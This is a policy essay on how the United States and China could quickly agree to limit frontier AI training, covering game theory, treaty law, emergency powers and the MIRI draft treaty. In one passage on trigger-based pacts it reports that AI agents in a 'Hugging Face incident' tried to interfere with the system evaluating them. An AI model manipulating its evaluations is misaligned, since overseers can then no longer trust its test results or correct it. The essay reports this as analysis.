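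Xi wants global rules made by consensus, with an important role for the United Nations. China has also founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years. The United States is unlikely to accept rules from a body that China founded and hosts.

Before their September summit, both governments signed the Carolina Principles, a G20 statement that discourages new laws written specifically for AI except for problems that existing laws don't cover. A binding cap on frontier training might qualify as an exception, but the statement shows that neither government had much interest in one.

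### The gap and the chips

Estimates of how far behind China is depend on what is measured. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the best open models six to seven months behind in hacking. In July, Finke estimated a gap of seven months overall. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real lead may be longer than any of these estimates.

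The smaller the American lead, the less China would lose by accepting a freeze at present levels. But a small lead also makes a freeze riskier for the United States. If the lead is three months, a Chinese company that cheated could catch up before the two governments had agreed on who would carry out inspections.

Chips are the main American advantage that China can't quickly copy. The Chinese company Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Washington could therefore offer access to chips in return for a limit on training. But it also has a reason not to want a limit, because if its chip controls work, the American lead will grow without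 any agreement. China also has strong reasons to build its own chips, so the offer will probably be worth less each year.

Congress could make it harder for a president to offer looser chip controls. In early December it was considering stricter controls as part of the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). A president can relax a Commerce Department rule fairly easily during a negotiation, but relaxing a statute may require another vote in Congress.

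Brookings argues for keeping chips out of the safety talks. It wants experts to exchange testing methods and other good practices without either side making concessions. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, also wants chips kept separate but would go further on safety, with limits on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. Keeping chips separate makes sense for a discussion of testing methods, but it is much harder to see how it would work for a freeze, since China would be giving up its chance to catch up and would want something in return.

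### A numerical example

A simple game shows how a shock could help or hurt the chances of restraint. Two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI companies or race. A country that races alone takes the lead and gains 4 points, while the other loses 4. If both race, neither gains a lead. Racing also creates a risk of disaster for both countries, which takes 3 points from each if one races and 4 from each if both do.

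A country that races alone therefore gets 4 − 3 = 1, and the other gets −4 − 3 = −7. Each gets −4 if both race and 0 if both hold back.

The United States and China would both be better off if both held back than if both raced. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, racing gets it 1 instead of 0, and if the other races, racing too gets it −4 instead of the −7 it would get by falling behind. So both race, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what one country gets before a shock and after each of three different shocks.

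| | Both restrain | It races alone | It restrains, the other races | Both race | Is mutual restraint stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shock | 0 | 1 | −7 | −4 | No |
| The danger doubles | 0 | −2 | −10 | −8 | Yes |
| The value of leading doubles | 0 | 5 | −11 | −4 | No |
| Both double | 0 | 2 | −14 | −8 | No |

Restraint is stable if the danger of one country racing is greater than the value of leading. This condition holds when the danger doubles, so neither country wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. If the value of leading doubles instead, the gain from breaking the agreement rises from 1 point to 5.

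A frightening event might raise both the danger that countries see in AI and the advantage they expect from leading. A model that did a year's AI research in a week would look more dangerous, but the country that had it might also expect a permanent lead. If both the danger and the advantage double, the countries face the original dilemma with higher stakes.

Even the helpful shock doesn't guarantee restraint. After the danger doubles, a country that expects the other to race should still race, because −8 is better than −10. If *p* is the probability that the other will hold back, restraining is worth −10(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth −2*p* − 8(1 − *p*), so restraining is better only when *p* is more than one half. If the danger had tripled instead, a probability of just over one sixth would be enough, so greater fear can partly make up for a lack of trust.

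The example so far treats the two countries as equals, but a freeze would leave the United States ahead. Suppose the danger has doubled and the frozen lead adds 3 points to the American payoff and subtracts 3 from China's. China would get −3 by complying and −2 by racing alone to overtake the United States, so it would race even though it fully recognized the danger. If the United States made a concession that moved 2 points from its own payoff to China's, China would get −1 and the United States 1, and both would do better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it.

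Chips are the obvious concession for the United States to offer, but they would also help China race if the agreement collapsed. Access to American models for defending Chinese networks might be safer, though Brookings cites the analyst Paul Triolo's view that offering such access is "politically radioactive" in Washington. A cap set somewhat above China's present level would also compensate China.

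I chose these numbers to illustrate the logic, and nobody knows the real ones. Governments also don't act as single players, and Washington and Beijing may disagree about what a shock meant. If only one of them becomes more afraid, the other still gains by racing. For example, if an American laboratory lost control of an AI system, Beijing might conclude that American companies were careless without concluding that Chinese companies were too.

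Mythos seems to have raised both numbers, which would explain why it led to talks with China and to tighter limits on foreign access.

### Pressure inside the United States

Many people calling for limits work for the companies that the limits would bind. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government could support developing these tools before it had decided to use them.

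Amodei's proposals have become stricter during 2026. In June, he compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed requiring outside testers to check any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei thought stronger rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", but he did not want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

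In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) also proposed letting government block risky training and making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

The proposed wait shows why domestic rules depend on what China does. If only American companies waited, 90 days would use up almost all of a three-month lead, and they might have to wait again for each big advance. The plan would need China to adopt a similar wait, or chip controls strong enough to slow China down. Anthropic has long campaigned for chip controls.

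David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that leading companies want rules they can afford and smaller competitors can't. Anthropic can pay for auditors more easily than a start-up can. But under the June proposal, testing would apply only above a compute threshold, which most start-ups would never reach, and a power to block training would fall mainly on companies like Anthropic. The objection is a good reason to examine where the threshold is set, but not to think the danger is invented.

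Some members of Congress want much more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) objects that the definitions would cover existing models. The bill has not become law, and one of Casar's priorities for the next Congress is now a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. A narrower bill might be more useful after a shock, because legislators could pass it without first arguing about which existing products it banned.

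The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The accord sets no limits, but it could speed up later controls because auditors would already know the companies' systems, or it could let politicians say they have dealt with the problem.

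Public campaigns like these are much harder to organise in China, so any similar pressure there is difficult to see from outside.

### Promises without an office to carry them out

Even if the leaders of both countries wanted the same thing, they might fail to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that can test frontier models, weigh the security and commercial consequences, negotiate internationally and get a decision from top leaders. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand the models well enough don't have the authority to give orders.

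In the United States, most of the testing expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small part of the Commerce Department. Companies give the center access to their models voluntarily, and it can't stop a release. In April, the White House pushed out the center's new head four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024, but only for nuclear risks. Bessent has Trump's confidence but only a small staff for AI.

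China also spreads responsibility for AI across its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army. It has a network of technical safety experts, but no body with clear authority to decide whether a frontier model is too dangerous.

The United States and China have already tried and failed to turn a conversation between their presidents into regular work on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the American president changed. Asia Society blames the lack of institutions with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. Brookings instead reports that the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought diplomats and political officials, and that the discussion drifted into trade complaints.

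The American government restricted Anthropic's models in June and wrote a complicated chip rule in November, so it can clearly act when it wants to. But both actions used an export licensing system that has existed for decades, with its own lawyers, forms and penalties. No comparable system exists for limiting what an American company trains at home, or for checking what a Chinese company trains. The two actions therefore support part of Asia Society's argument, since governments moved fastest where they already had an office to do the work.

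Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce a loose set of arrangements, including expert exchanges and small confidence-building steps, rather than a single arms control treaty. A shock could shorten this, but it could also come when nobody on either side has both the knowledge to draft a limit and the authority to offer it. Asia Society doesn't claim that bureaucracy matters more than distrust.

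### What could other countries do?

Britain has the most developed plan. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026).

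The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus and normally produces political commitments rather than binding rules, and its members recently signed principles that discourage AI laws. Human control is probably the easiest part to agree on, because Xi already uses almost the same term and nobody has defined it. Independent checks would require much more of both governments.

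Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). That avoids driving companies away, but it means Britain will be asking others for checks that it doesn't yet require by law.

Other countries could also make a treaty without the two powers. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It entered into force in 2021, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined. A training cap signed only by countries without frontier developers would likewise not bind the countries that have them, although it could stop companies from moving to the signatory countries to avoid limits at home.

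Some smaller countries could slow everyone's frontier AI development if they acted together, but they are far more likely to help enforce a deal between Washington and Beijing than to impose one on them. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can build, and Malaysia and Singapore host data centres that Chinese companies want to rent. However, Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, and the Dutch government has mostly followed American policy on chip exports.

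The EU can set conditions for selling AI to its 450 million people, and companies may find it simpler to meet those conditions everywhere. But these rules have little effect on a model that a company trains in Texas and keeps out of Europe, or uses only for its own research.

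## Which legal forms can bind states within days or weeks?

The United Nations Security Council can bind every UN member in a day, and two governments can make a treaty that binds them as soon as they sign it. International law would therefore not delay an AI control by much. National law is usually slower, because an agreement between the United States and China stops companies from training a model only if each government has the legal power to stop them.

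Most of the rules for making treaties are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China is a party. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept most of its rules as customary law, which comes from the settled practice of states.

### A Security Council resolution

The Security Council must find a threat to international peace before it can use its powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It has read "threat" broadly, and in 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. A binding resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

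The UN Security Council can act within days. When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the Council demanded a withdrawal the same day and banned trade with Iraq four days later. No parliament has to approve such a decision, so Resolution 1373 could bind every member at once.

Only the Council can undo a resolution that has no end date, and any permanent member can veto the repeal. The Council's trade ban on Iraq lasted almost thirteen years. A US president could leave a treaty limiting AI training after giving notice, but could not leave the same limit in a Council resolution without China's agreement. Russia would also have to let the resolution pass, and might want something in return. The Council could not punish the United States or China for cheating, since each would veto the attempt.

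A resolution therefore suits rules aimed mainly at other countries. If the two powers had already agreed on a limit, a resolution could also extend it to those countries.

### Agreements that bind on signature

States can agree that their signatures alone will make a treaty binding, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for the hotline between their capitals. This is the fastest way for two countries to bind each other, as long as both governments can sign without further domestic approval.

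In American law, a "treaty" needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one. The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty quickly, 50 days after it was signed. But presidents make most international agreements as executive agreements, which don't need that two-thirds vote. Some rest on a statute, and others only on the president's constitutional powers. Both kinds bind the United States under international law just as a treaty does.

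An executive agreement made on the US president's own authority doesn't give the president any new power over companies. It may also conflict with a 1961 US arms control law, which bars the president from agreeing to limit the armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. A cap on commercial training probably wouldn't count as such a limit, but a cap that also covered the Pentagon's own models might.

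Executive agreements are also easy to abandon. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Senate approval doesn't reliably prevent withdrawal either, because presidents have left arms control treaties without asking the Senate.

### How China ratifies

China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify "treaties and important agreements". The committee has about 170 members and acts for the full legislature between its annual sessions. A 1990 law on treaty procedure lists the treaties that must go to the committee, including political treaties, those that conflict with existing Chinese law, and those whose parties have agreed to require ratification. After the committee votes, China's president formally ratifies the treaty.

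Agreements outside that list follow a lighter procedure. Some need approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. Others take effect on signature, and the ministry responsible then files them with the State Council. A training cap could plausibly count as a political treaty, but Chinese leaders would have a good deal of freedom in how they classify it.

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress normally meets every two months, but it can hold special sessions. In July 2023 it announced one, met the next day and replaced the foreign minister. It almost never refuses what the leadership proposes, so ratification could take two days if Xi wanted it to. He could also leave a signed treaty unratified indefinitely. In 1996 China signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. It still hasn't ratified the treaty, and many observers think it is waiting for the United States to ratify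 first.

### Provisional application

If a treaty needs ratification, states can apply it before they ratify. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this when the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. They can apply all or part of the treaty, so they could start with a training limit and leave inspections until later.

The UN General Assembly's *Provisional application of treaties* (2021) contains guidelines by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, on applying a treaty before it enters into force. Unless the states agree otherwise, provisional application is legally binding, and a state that breaches it is responsible as it would be for any other breach. States can arrange it through a separate treaty, a decision at a conference, or a declaration by one state that the others accept. It ends when the treaty enters into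 force, or when a state tells the others that it does not intend to join.

The parties can decide how easy it is to exit. One clause in the United Nations collection of examples lets a state stop by sending written notice. Another, from a 2009 agreement on the European human rights convention, lets the arrangement end only when the main text takes effect or the parties agree.

Provisional application of a treaty can last for decades. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed most world trade after the Second World War, applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

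Under the guidelines, a state can't use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to carry out a treaty it is provisionally applying. Suppose the United States provisionally applied a training cap and an American court then ruled that the president had no power to enforce it on companies. Companies could then keep training above the cap, and the United States would be in breach. Governments can avoid this by promising to apply a treaty only as far as their own law permits, but the scope of such a promise can be disputed. Russia signed an energy treaty with such wording in 1994 and never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators decided that Russia had been bound by the whole treaty, and ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

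### An interim deal before a full treaty

Governments can also agree to crude, temporary limits while they negotiate a fuller treaty. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers each had for five years. Congress approved it by a simple majority in each house, and it took effect in October, 130 days after signature.

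The 1972 US-Soviet freeze on strategic missile launchers expired in 1977, before the full treaty meant to replace it was ready. Both governments announced that they would keep to the old limits anyway. They signed the replacement treaty, SALT II, in 1979, but it never entered into force.

This precedent is encouraging in one way, because a temporary limit survived without legal force. But the two sides had roughly comparable arsenals, and neither was about to overtake the other. An interim freeze on AI would keep the United States ahead, so China would have more reason to let it lapse if the full treaty was delayed.

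### Technical annexes that change unless states object

Shipping law has a different shortcut, called tacit acceptance. Under the 1974 convention on safety at sea, governments adopt changes to the technical rules, which then take effect unless enough states object. The previous version required two-thirds of its parties to explicitly accept each amendment, and none of the amendments adopted from 1966 onwards received enough acceptances.

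A change goes through unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least half the world's tonnage. States normally have two years to object, and never less than one, and the change takes effect six months after that period ends. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this procedure to introduce new security rules for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and which took effect in July 2004.

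The Chemical Weapons Convention is quicker. If its executive council recommends a technical change and no party objects within 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after the parties are notified of its approval. Both procedures need an existing treaty, so neither could produce the first limit on AI, but they would matter a great deal for updating it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could get about five times as much out of the same amount of compute by the end of the 18 months that shipping law requires before a new threshold takes effect. Under the chemical weapons procedure, they could get a little over twice as much.

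Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow even faster changes. Its technical body could change definitions and methods itself, subject to a veto by an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. The council could also amend the main text by consensus, without asking the other parties. The treaty gains this speed by giving two countries control over everyone else's obligations, which other governments may find hard to accept.

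### Fast promises that don't bind

Leaders can make a political commitment without anyone else's consent. In November 2013 Iran and six other powers announced a plan under which Iran would limit its nuclear programme for six months in return for some relief from sanctions. The plan took effect in January 2014, and they extended it until they reached a fuller deal in July 2015. That deal was also a political commitment, and Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018.

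Governments can be faster still if each announces what it will do and invites the other to match it. In August 1991, a failed coup by hardliners against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, raised fears about who controlled thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across the Soviet Union. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October, eight days later.

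The United States and the Soviet Union withdrew thousands of nuclear weapons without a treaty, a vote or inspections. American officials later doubted that Russia had completed its withdrawals, but had no agreed way to check. A similar exchange of pledges on AI would be harder to carry out, because Bush and Gorbachev were giving orders to their own armed forces, whereas the people training frontier models mostly work for private companies.

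### What each government can order at home

American officials have the most power over chip exports. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. In August 2022 the department used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China and Russia without a licence.

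The order against Anthropic in June 2026 took the same form. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Export law fits this use awkwardly, because a customer who queries a model never receives its weights. The letter, which Bloomberg published, relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, yet it covered nearly all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". The department could argue that foreign laboratories copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own on the answers. But under the department's past guidance, the mere possibility of access to a technology is not an export.

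The order shut the models down everywhere only because Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality. A company that could might have kept serving Americans. The department loosened the restriction as easily as it had imposed it. According to Tech Policy Press, a second letter about two weeks later let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again.

Export controls barely apply to a training run inside the United States, because nothing leaves the country. The department might bar a laboratory's foreign staff from working with the weights, which would slow the run and exclude people who could fix a safety problem.

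The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, comes closer. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey by the legal research institute LawAI, suggests two ways to use it. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its conditions, or order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. LawAI says this would be a more aggressive use of the act than any before, and no president has used the power to allocate goods since the end of the Cold War. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, doubts that the act could be used even to require reviews of models. The act may also be unavailable. In September, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported that it was due to expire in December. Trump said at the time that existing laws were enough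 to deal with AI threats.

Other emergency laws look weaker. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers dealings with foreigners and has an exception for "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A section of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president, in an emergency, close certain devices that emit radio waves. Lawyers can stretch that to cover data centres, but LawAI says no president has used it. A Security Council resolution would be of limited help, because an American law of 1945 lets the president carry out the Council's sanctions only by cutting economic relations and communications with foreign countries.

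A general power to license models or stop training would need a new statute, and Just Security expects courts to block any permit system created without one. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) adds that the US government has no standard way to assess a dangerous model or choose a proportionate remedy. Some members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to build shutdown mechanisms into their systems. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* opposes the idea.

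China's government has clearer power over releases. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators act against services offered to the public but exempt research that a company keeps to itself. Regulators can also act quickly under broader laws. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, they ordered app stores to remove its app.

No published Chinese law appears to give officials a specific power to halt a training run for safety reasons. In practice, they could probably tell the company to stop, since Chinese companies rarely challenge such instructions in court. A 2020 law allows temporary export controls of up to two years on chips and other technology not yet on the control list.

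| Action | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run | No clear power. The Defense Production Act is untested for this | No specific published power, but an instruction would probably work |
| Stop a release | Foreign access only, on a disputed legal basis. A ban at home needs a new law | Yes, for services offered to the public |
| Stop a chip shipment | Yes, for exports. Sales at home depend on the Defense Production Act | Yes, for exports. Officials can also tell companies what not to buy |

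The Chinese government could therefore carry out a sudden agreement more easily than the American one. This might make American negotiators more willing to believe that China could comply, but they still wouldn't know whether it had.

### A 90-day limit, step by step

Suppose an American company shows that its model can do a year of AI research in a week, and both presidents are frightened enough to want a pause. They agree that for 90 days nobody in either country will train a model using more than a set amount of computation. Runs already under way must stop, but companies can save their progress and resume later.

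The quickest binding form would be an agreement between the two governments that takes effect on signature and expires automatically. The times below are rough estimates of the fastest plausible pace, and several steps overlap.

| Step | Time needed | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|
| The presidents agree on the aim | 1 day | Day 1 |
| Officials settle the text, starting from a complete draft | 5 days | Day 6 |
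| The White House clears it as an executive agreement, and China's State Council approves it | 1 day | Day 7 |
| Both sides sign | Same day | Day 7 |
| China's Standing Committee ratifies, if Beijing insists on it | 2 days | Day 9 |
| Chinese regulators instruct their companies | 1 day | Day 8 |
| American companies promise the government in writing to comply | 6 days, during the drafting | Day 7 |
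| The president issues an order under the Defense Production Act against any company that refuses | 1 day, if lawyers have prepared it | Day 8 |
| Congress passes a law, if it starts on day 1 | 13 days | Day 14 |

If every American company cooperated and China did not require ratification, the limit could apply in practice on day 8. The five days for drafting are the most optimistic figure here. Unless a complete draft already existed, officials would have to define a training run, choose a threshold and decide whether military projects count, which could easily take months.

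Each American company should make its promise to the government separately, because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product may break antitrust law. The Defense Production Act can protect companies that make a joint agreement with the president's approval, and LawAI notes that such an agreement could cover a pause in training. But the procedure is slow. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials began work on an agreement for medical supplies in May 2020, and it took effect in August.

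A company that refused to comply would probably sue. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, without clear authority from Congress. A judge ruled against him three weeks later, but the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court also ruled against him, 55 days after the seizure. Planning to rely on an illegal order would be a poor way to start a treaty, but an order on AI training might likewise survive for much of a 90-day limit even if it was illegal. The company might also get it suspended within days.

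A statute would remove most of this doubt. Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue in 13 days, during a financial panic and after the House had voted it down once. It authorised military force three days after the attacks of September 2001, but in a short resolution that gave the president the power in one sentence of about sixty words. Legislators who had never seen a bill on training limits would probably take longer than in either case.

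If the agreement bound both states on day 7 and an American company kept training until Congress acted on day 14, the United States would be in breach for a week. To avoid this, the agreement could start the limit once both governments had confirmed in writing that their national orders were in place. This might delay the limit by a week, but both states would be able to comply when the 90 days began.

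### Which form for which control

| What governments want to do | Most suitable form | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the largest training runs while lawyers draft an agreement | Matching national announcements | Nobody has to negotiate a text |
| Open a channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreement in force on signature | Companies don't have to do anything |
| Limit the largest runs for 90 days | Executive agreement in force on signature, with national orders ready | The limit would be largely over before the Senate voted |
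| Keep advanced chips out of other countries | Political commitment, carried out through export controls | Both governments already have the powers |
| Ban the sharing of stolen model weights everywhere | Security Council resolution | It binds every UN member at once |
| Cap training for several years | Treaty, applied provisionally until ratification | Legislatures have time to approve it and pass the laws it needs |
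| Lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve | Technical annex with tacit acceptance | States don't have to ratify each change |

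## What should a rapidly made AI agreement contain, and how should it end?

Proposals for an AI agreement range from a list of actions prohibited for all AI systems to a worldwide halt on work towards superintelligence. The milder ones would be quicker to agree on but would usually restrict less.

### Five proposals, from mild to strict

A red line is an outcome or use of AI that every government agrees to forbid, such as a system that copies itself onto other computers without permission. In September 2025, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. It asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and more than 300 prominent people signed it.

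By 5 December 2026 governments had not agreed on any such limits, though support for international AI controls had grown. On 22 September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration in Paris that commits them to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The declaration contains no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Two weeks later the head of the UN urged nations to establish AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges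 nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). That year would end almost eleven months after the campaigners' deadline.

Governments can agree on red lines fairly easily because nobody wants to cross them, but it is hard to tell when a system is about to cross one. Finke notes that limits on capabilities would address the danger directly, whereas a compute cap limits only a proxy for it, but nobody has defined those capabilities in a way that developers couldn't get around.

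A pact to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, which was the aim of Bessent's protocol of May 2026, would also require little of the two governments. Scher and colleagues list similar steps that governments could take now, including better security at AI projects and joint US-Chinese standards for open models that might help someone make a biological weapon. Open models complicate such a pact. The best of them are only six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so a pact that covered only theft might delay a terrorist by about half a year. A pact that restricted open release would mostly affect Chinese companies.

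A trigger-based pact would define warning signs in advance and specify what must slow down when they appear. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) suggests several signs, including rapid growth in the AI research that AI does by itself, sharp movement towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities, and unusual increases in computing power. Wagman, who once chaired Israel's authority on money laundering and terrorist financing, wants a pact that works without trust because cheating is easy enough to detect and has consequences serious enough to deter it.

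Governments might accept a trigger sooner than a cap, because a trigger changes nothing until it goes off and neither side knows whose company will set it off. But rivals could argue for months about whether an increase was "unusual". If the company's home government decides, the pact will have the flaw that Italy's expert found in the Chernobyl convention. Some of the signs may already have appeared. Wagman's list includes increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Drafters today would have to decide whether that counted.

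A limit on automated AI research would restrict what companies are doing now. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which more than twenty civil society groups have signed, asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) until it can be done safely. Companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. The signatories want governments to turn these into a common threshold that outsiders verify, and to start negotiating now. This proposal best fits a shock like the model that does a year's research in a week. But an AI engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug is already using AI for AI research, so negotiators would have to decide how much of this use to allow.

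The strictest proposal is a halt to work towards superintelligence.

| Proposal | What developers would give up | Could it begin at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Little, if present models are well short of the lines | Yes, as a promise, but without reliable tests |
| Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors | Possibly the open release of their best models | Security measures could. Limits on open release would need China's agreement |
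| Triggers | Nothing until a warning sign appears | Only once governments agree on the signs and on who judges them |
| Limit on automated AI research | Probably their fastest route to better models | A crude version might. A verified threshold could not |
| Halt | Frontier training and much research | Companies could stop their largest runs. The rest would take months or years |

### The MIRI draft, article by article

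The most complete text for a halt is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published it in November 2025. The draft has fifteen articles, and Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as guesses that need more study.

Article IV sets the central limits, measured in FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list. Training above 10²⁴ is banned, and so is further training above 10²³ for models that existed before the agreement.

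One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ training operations a second under good conditions. Sixteen of them would reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations in 10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) seconds, or about a week, and the ban at 10²⁴ operations in two years. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips would reach the ban in 10²⁴ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. The draft would therefore ban training runs far smaller than those frontier companies do now. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, was trained with three times as much computation as the draft allows. Companies could keep running the models they already have.

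The last column of the table is a rough judgement, based partly on the draft's own timetable.

| Article | What it requires | Could it begin at once? |
|---|---|---|
| I, II | No party develops superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Yes, as a promise |
| III | A council, at first only the United States and China, decides by consensus. A technical body runs the system | The council could meet within days. The technical body would need staff |
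| IV | Training limits | The ban could, with national orders in place. Approvals need inspectors |
| V | Owners put every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into monitored sites within 120 days | Only for the largest data centres |
| VI | Monitors track new AI chips from the factory. Non-parties normally can't buy any | Export bans could. Tracking could not |
| VII | Inspectors and instruments check what the chips are doing. Owners switch off chips that nobody can check | Switching off could. Good instruments may take years |
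| VIII, IX | Governments ban or supervise research into better general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips | Cuts in public funding could. Bans need new laws |
| X | Parties share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and admit inspectors at 24 hours' notice | Some intelligence sharing could |
| XI | A party answers a complaint within five days | Yes, between the two governments |
| XII | Parties may use sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force to stop superintelligence | States already have the means |
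| XIII | The technical body tests models trained within the limits | No |
| XIV, XV | The parties hold a review every three years. The agreement has no end date, and leaving takes 12 months' notice | These apply later |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so Article V would affect a well-funded university laboratory but very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

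Scher and colleagues would start with the biggest sites, which are easiest to find and hold most of the chips. Governments would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest would take up to two years. The order is sensible, but the timetable conflicts with Article V of the treaty, which gives parties 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above 16 chips. A government that followed the timetable would be in breach by the fifth month.

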